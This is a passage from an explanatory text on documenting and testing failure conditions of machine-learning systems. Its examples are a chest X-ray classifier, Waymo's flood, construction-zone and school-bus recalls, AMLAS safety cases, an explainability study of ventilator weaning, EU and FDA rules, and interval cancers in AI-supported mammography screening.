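If the true miss rate is within its interval, the expected number of misses is between 12 and 26 a year. At the miss rate for other films, the classifier would still miss 9, so rotation accounts for about 9 extra misses a year. Exposure should have its own line in the record because it differs between hospitals.

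The team should also record the candidate failure conditions it rejected and the number of cases it based each rejection on, because a small test can miss a real difference.

### Choosing a response

| Response | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the condition from use | A way to recognise it before the classifier's output matters | Also gives up the cases the classifier gets right |
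| Warn the user | A user who can act in time | People stop noticing frequent warnings |
| Add a sensor | A sensor that works under the same condition | Cost, and a new source of false alarms |
| Add a human check | A person who has enough time and information | The person makes mistakes too |
| Retrain | Correctly labelled examples of the condition | Can cause new failures elsewhere |

Excluding rotated films from the classifier can do harm. If the hospital changes nothing else, the 72 pneumothoraces a year that the classifier would have moved up the queue will stay in the routine queue. The hospital gains little in return, because films the classifier misses wait there anyway. Exclusion helps only if staff had been treating the classifier's negative answers as reassurance, or if a radiologist now reads the rotated films sooner, which means putting about 12 films a day ahead of others.

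A human check is weaker when the person can see the classifier's answer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, 379 of them with cancer. They found 307 of the cancers on their own and 284 with AI support. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. They also raised far fewer false alarms, so the AI may have made them more reluctant to call anything suspicious. For the rotated films, the radiologist should form an opinion before seeing the classifier's output.

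### Flooded roads

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Three of its recalls show how these responses work on the road, and each began with a different kind of mistake.

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the agency, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. A test that only measured whether the system detects floodwater would have counted this as a success. The failure was driving on, so a condition record for a driving system has to define failure by the car's behaviour as well as the classifier's output.

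Waymo restricted its operating domain the same day and four days later decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Nobody can list in advance every road that will flood, so Waymo relied on the weather and the map, which it could check. Its cars no longer drive at times and places where they are more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This rule will keep cars off many dry roads, and it could still miss a flood caused by a burst water main in dry weather.

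The restriction was an interim remedy. Waymo was still developing the final one when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Waymo could restrict use within hours because it owns and controls the whole fleet. A carmaker that has sold its cars can't act as fast, and a hospital supplier has to rely on each hospital to follow new instructions.

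### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes that NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes as improving awareness of closures and the response to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. If the April measures mainly concerned planned closures and their signs, they would have done little to stop a car from driving between cones. A team that records a condition after its first few failures should look for other situations that belong under the same condition, and test them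 before it lifts a restriction.

Waymo gives two causes, which may have acted together. The system sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Training on more images of cones could reduce the recognition failures but would not fix how the system prioritises hazards.

The first version of the report, sent by Waymo to NHTSA on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. The 2 July version lists specific changes. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Even if the other changes fail and the car enters a construction zone, slowing down limits the harm.

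Waymo began the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the driverless fleet on 29 June. The recall report contains no test results and no failure rate from before or after the change.

### School buses, and why a new version needs old tests

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

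NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the failure to a combination of old and new software. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After the update, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove past. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before.

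Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. The company noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, identified the cause in October, and decided on 30 October to make an urgent software fix. All 3,067 affected vehicles had the fix by 17 November. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

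The same thing can happen to a classifier. Retraining changes a network's weights throughout, so a repair for one condition can cause failures under another. Suppose the hospital retrains its model on more rotated films, and the miss rate on them falls from 20% to 8%. The miss rate on portable films, meanwhile, rises from 10% to 16%. Leaving aside films that are both, a hospital with 90 pneumothoraces a year on rotated films and 300 on portable ones would have these results:

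| | Rotated films | Portable films | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| New version | 7 | 48 | 55 |

The retraining did what the team wanted and left patients worse off.

The team should therefore run the old and new versions on the same films for every condition in its records, including those that caused no trouble before, and count the films that only the old version classified correctly. If the team retrained on the original rotated test films, it needs new ones for testing. It should also repeat slice discovery on the new version's errors, since these may form groups that didn't exist before. In a car, the tests have to cover the whole system. Testing Waymo's new predictions alone might have shown an improvement, because the harm came from how another part of the software used them.

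### When the human check fails

The software fix didn't end the school-bus problem. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

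The car stopped and requested help, as a system with a good monitor should, but the person gave the wrong answer. A company that relies on a human check therefore needs to measure that check's error rate separately, under the condition in which it relies on it. Waymo could also have the car wait whenever either the software or the assistant indicates that the signals may be active, though this would cause some unnecessary stops.

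This case also shows the value of outside observers. The bus carried cameras that record passing vehicles, and the Austin school district reported several such incidents. A company that reviewed only the events its own software flagged could miss cases in which neither the software nor the assistant detected a problem.

### Putting conditions into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a main claim, such as "the classifier is safe for sorting chest films at this hospital", and divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly.

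Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process for building such an argument while the model is being developed, along with patterns for the argument itself. A condition such as rotated films can enter at each of its six stages:

1. Scoping the assurance work. The team describes the use and the operating domain, and lists any conditions it excludes.
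2. Setting safety requirements. It might require the classifier to miss at most 12% of pneumothoraces on rotated films.
3. Managing the data. It shows that the training and test sets contain enough rotated films.
4. Training the model. It explains its choices, such as giving rotated films extra weight.
5. Verifying the model. It reports the miss rate on held-out rotated films.
6. Deploying the model. It shows that the monitor, the reading queue and the staff deal with the misses that remain.

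In the hospital's record, the miss rate on rotated films is 20%, and even the lower end of the interval is above 12%. The claim at the fifth stage is therefore false. The team can improve the model, remove rotated films from the operating domain, or argue that prompt reading by a radiologist makes a higher miss rate acceptable. The last option requires evidence that radiologists read the films within an hour, including at night.

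*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence, but even a safety case that long can omit a condition. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness, and a team could meet a performance requirement with one average figure. A reviewer should compare the safety case with the full set of condition records and ask about every record it omits.

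### What explanations can support

Explanations can also serve as evidence in a safety case, though they support fewer claims than their developers might hope. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) describe a network that uses 25 items from an intensive care patient's record to predict whether the patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean putting it back urgently, while leaving it in too long raises the risk of pneumonia. The network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a simpler model that people can inspect directly. The researchers chose the network and used explanations to make up for its opacity.

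Jia and colleagues first had to decide whether to train on patients whose breathing tube had to be put back within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that this patient still needed the ventilator. The researchers then estimated how much each training example had influenced the other network's prediction. Of the 15 patients who did most to push it towards the wrong answer, three had needed the tube put back. Jia and colleagues left this group out of the training data. The evidence for that decision is thin, since it comes largely from one test patient and overall accuracy had hardly changed. The hospital will still treat patients like those left out, so they are a possible failure condition to test.

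Jia and colleagues next ranked the 25 items by their average influence on the output. Sedation, the level of oxygen supplied and the ventilator's mode came first, while age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. Clinicians and the medical literature supported this order. The researchers reasonably used the ranking as evidence that the network relies on medically relevant information, but it doesn't show that error rates are equal across patient groups. A network can make more mistakes in one ethnic group even if ethnicity has little influence on its output, for example if a sensor reads less accurately on dark skin.

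Finally, they looked for the smallest changes to one patient's record that would switch the answer from "keep the ventilator" to "ready". The program had to change at least five items, which they took as a sign of robustness for this patient. They acknowledge that one patient isn't enough. The program may also have missed a smaller change, so the true minimum could be lower.

In two of the three altered records, the network predicts that the patient is ready to have the breathing tube removed, even though the patient is still receiving 100% oxygen. Doctors normally want a patient to manage on much less oxygen first, so "high oxygen after a successful breathing trial" is a candidate condition for failure. But those two records also combine a successful breathing trial with no spontaneous breaths, which makes little medical sense, so such a patient may never occur in practice. The team would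 have to find real patients on high oxygen and check the network's predictions for them.

Jia and colleagues drew the safety argument as a diagram and marked the unfinished parts. They had not covered data quality or software correctness, and the claim of robustness needed data from more patients. They see no role for explanations in showing that the software is correctly built. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves, and that their evidence would not justify using the network on patients.

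Jia and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is good, and that different tests rank different methods highest. They add that an explanation describes what a model does, but judging whether the model is right to do it takes a clinician. For images, they warn that the area a heatmap marks may not correspond to anything medically meaningful, and they prefer methods that test named concepts. Given the results with planted hospital tags, a reviewer should be stricter and accept a heatmap only as a reason to run a test. Jia and colleagues also advise producing new explanations whenever the model changes.

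### What European and American rules require

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the current text of the rule, requires instructions for use to state the system's expected accuracy and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on it. The instructions must also describe circumstances that could create risks to health or safety, including misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. They must report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

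A good record of failure conditions contains most of the information required for these instructions. The word "foreseeable" matters because a duty to disclose only known conditions would favour a maker that had never looked for any.

The European Commission's *Article 72* also legally requires makers to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan.

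Most of this is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Medical devices fall under the later date, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The regulation doesn't mention the monitoring duty, but it postpones the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the duty can have little effect before those dates.

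Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A diagnostic classifier sold to private clinics in July 2028 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, and its maker would have a reason to avoid large improvements. According to another law firm, Osborne Clarke, the Commission has separately proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of these requirements.

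For cars, however, the European Commission's *Article 109* only requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain rules for approving vehicles. The duty to list known limitations therefore doesn't directly bind the maker of a pedestrian detector.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025. The guidance covers devices from design to maintenance. It recommends that makers describe known limitations to users and plan how to monitor performance, and it includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of what a model does and how well. The guidance will not be binding even when final, and the FDA has put the final version on the second of its two priority lists.

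The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a maker obtain approval for future changes in advance. Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop and validate them, and their possible effects. A maker could use such a plan to commit to testing every new version on all its recorded failure conditions, with a maximum error rate for each.

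American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA usually learns about failure conditions after the vehicles are on the road, through recalls like Waymo's or investigations like the one into Tesla.

### Cancers that surface years later

A missed cancer is harder to notice than a driving mistake such as passing a stopped school bus. If a classifier and a radiologist both miss a breast cancer, the woman receives a letter telling her that all is well, and nobody knows about the error until, perhaps, she finds a lump a year later. Doctors call this an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a large Swedish trial, defines interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the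 last scheduled one.

A hospital that counts only the cancers found at screening will overrate its classifier. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer:

| | Cancers | Score of 10 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 949 | 880 (92.7%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Interval cancers | 305 | 122 (40.0%) | 23 (7.5%) |
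| All | 1,254 | 1,002 (79.9%) | 26 (2.1%) |

Of the 26 cancers with the lowest score, 23 were found only after the screening. Leaving them out would make the program appear to give its lowest score to about one cancer in 300 instead of about one in 50.

The Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the other, a program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. The results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined.

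There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is about 82 and 93 cancers, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as they had set out to do. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the interval includes 1.

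Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Some of the additional cancers were probably growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years, so the rise in sensitivity overstates how many missed cancers the program prevented.

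The trial supports using this procedure in programmes like Sweden's. It provides less evidence about the program's own failure conditions, because it measured the program and the radiologists together. Gommers and colleagues did find the improvement in sensitivity at all ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers still confined to where they began.

Some interval cancers develop after the screening, so someone has to check the earlier mammogram to tell whether a cancer was missed. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, did this for 429 women in southern Sweden. Two radiologists sorted the earlier images into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs and those on which the first readers should have seen it. They also checked whether an AI system had marked the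 right place. A team looking for failure conditions can do the same, then search the true misses for shared properties.

Failures under rare conditions will take years to show up this way. Suppose a programme screens 50,000 women a year, and 5% of them have breast implants. At the trial's rate, doctors would expect about four interval cancers a year among these 2,500 women. If the classifier's failures on implants doubled that rate, there would be about eight. Chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year out of 20, so a single year's figures would be weak evidence. They would also arrive two years late, when the hospital may be using a different version of the classifier.

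Hospitals should store each image with the classifier's output and version number, and add the diagnosis when it arrives. They need the version number to tell which model made a mistake. They can also run every new version on the stored mammograms of women whose cancers were found later, and learn within days whether it would miss those cancers too.
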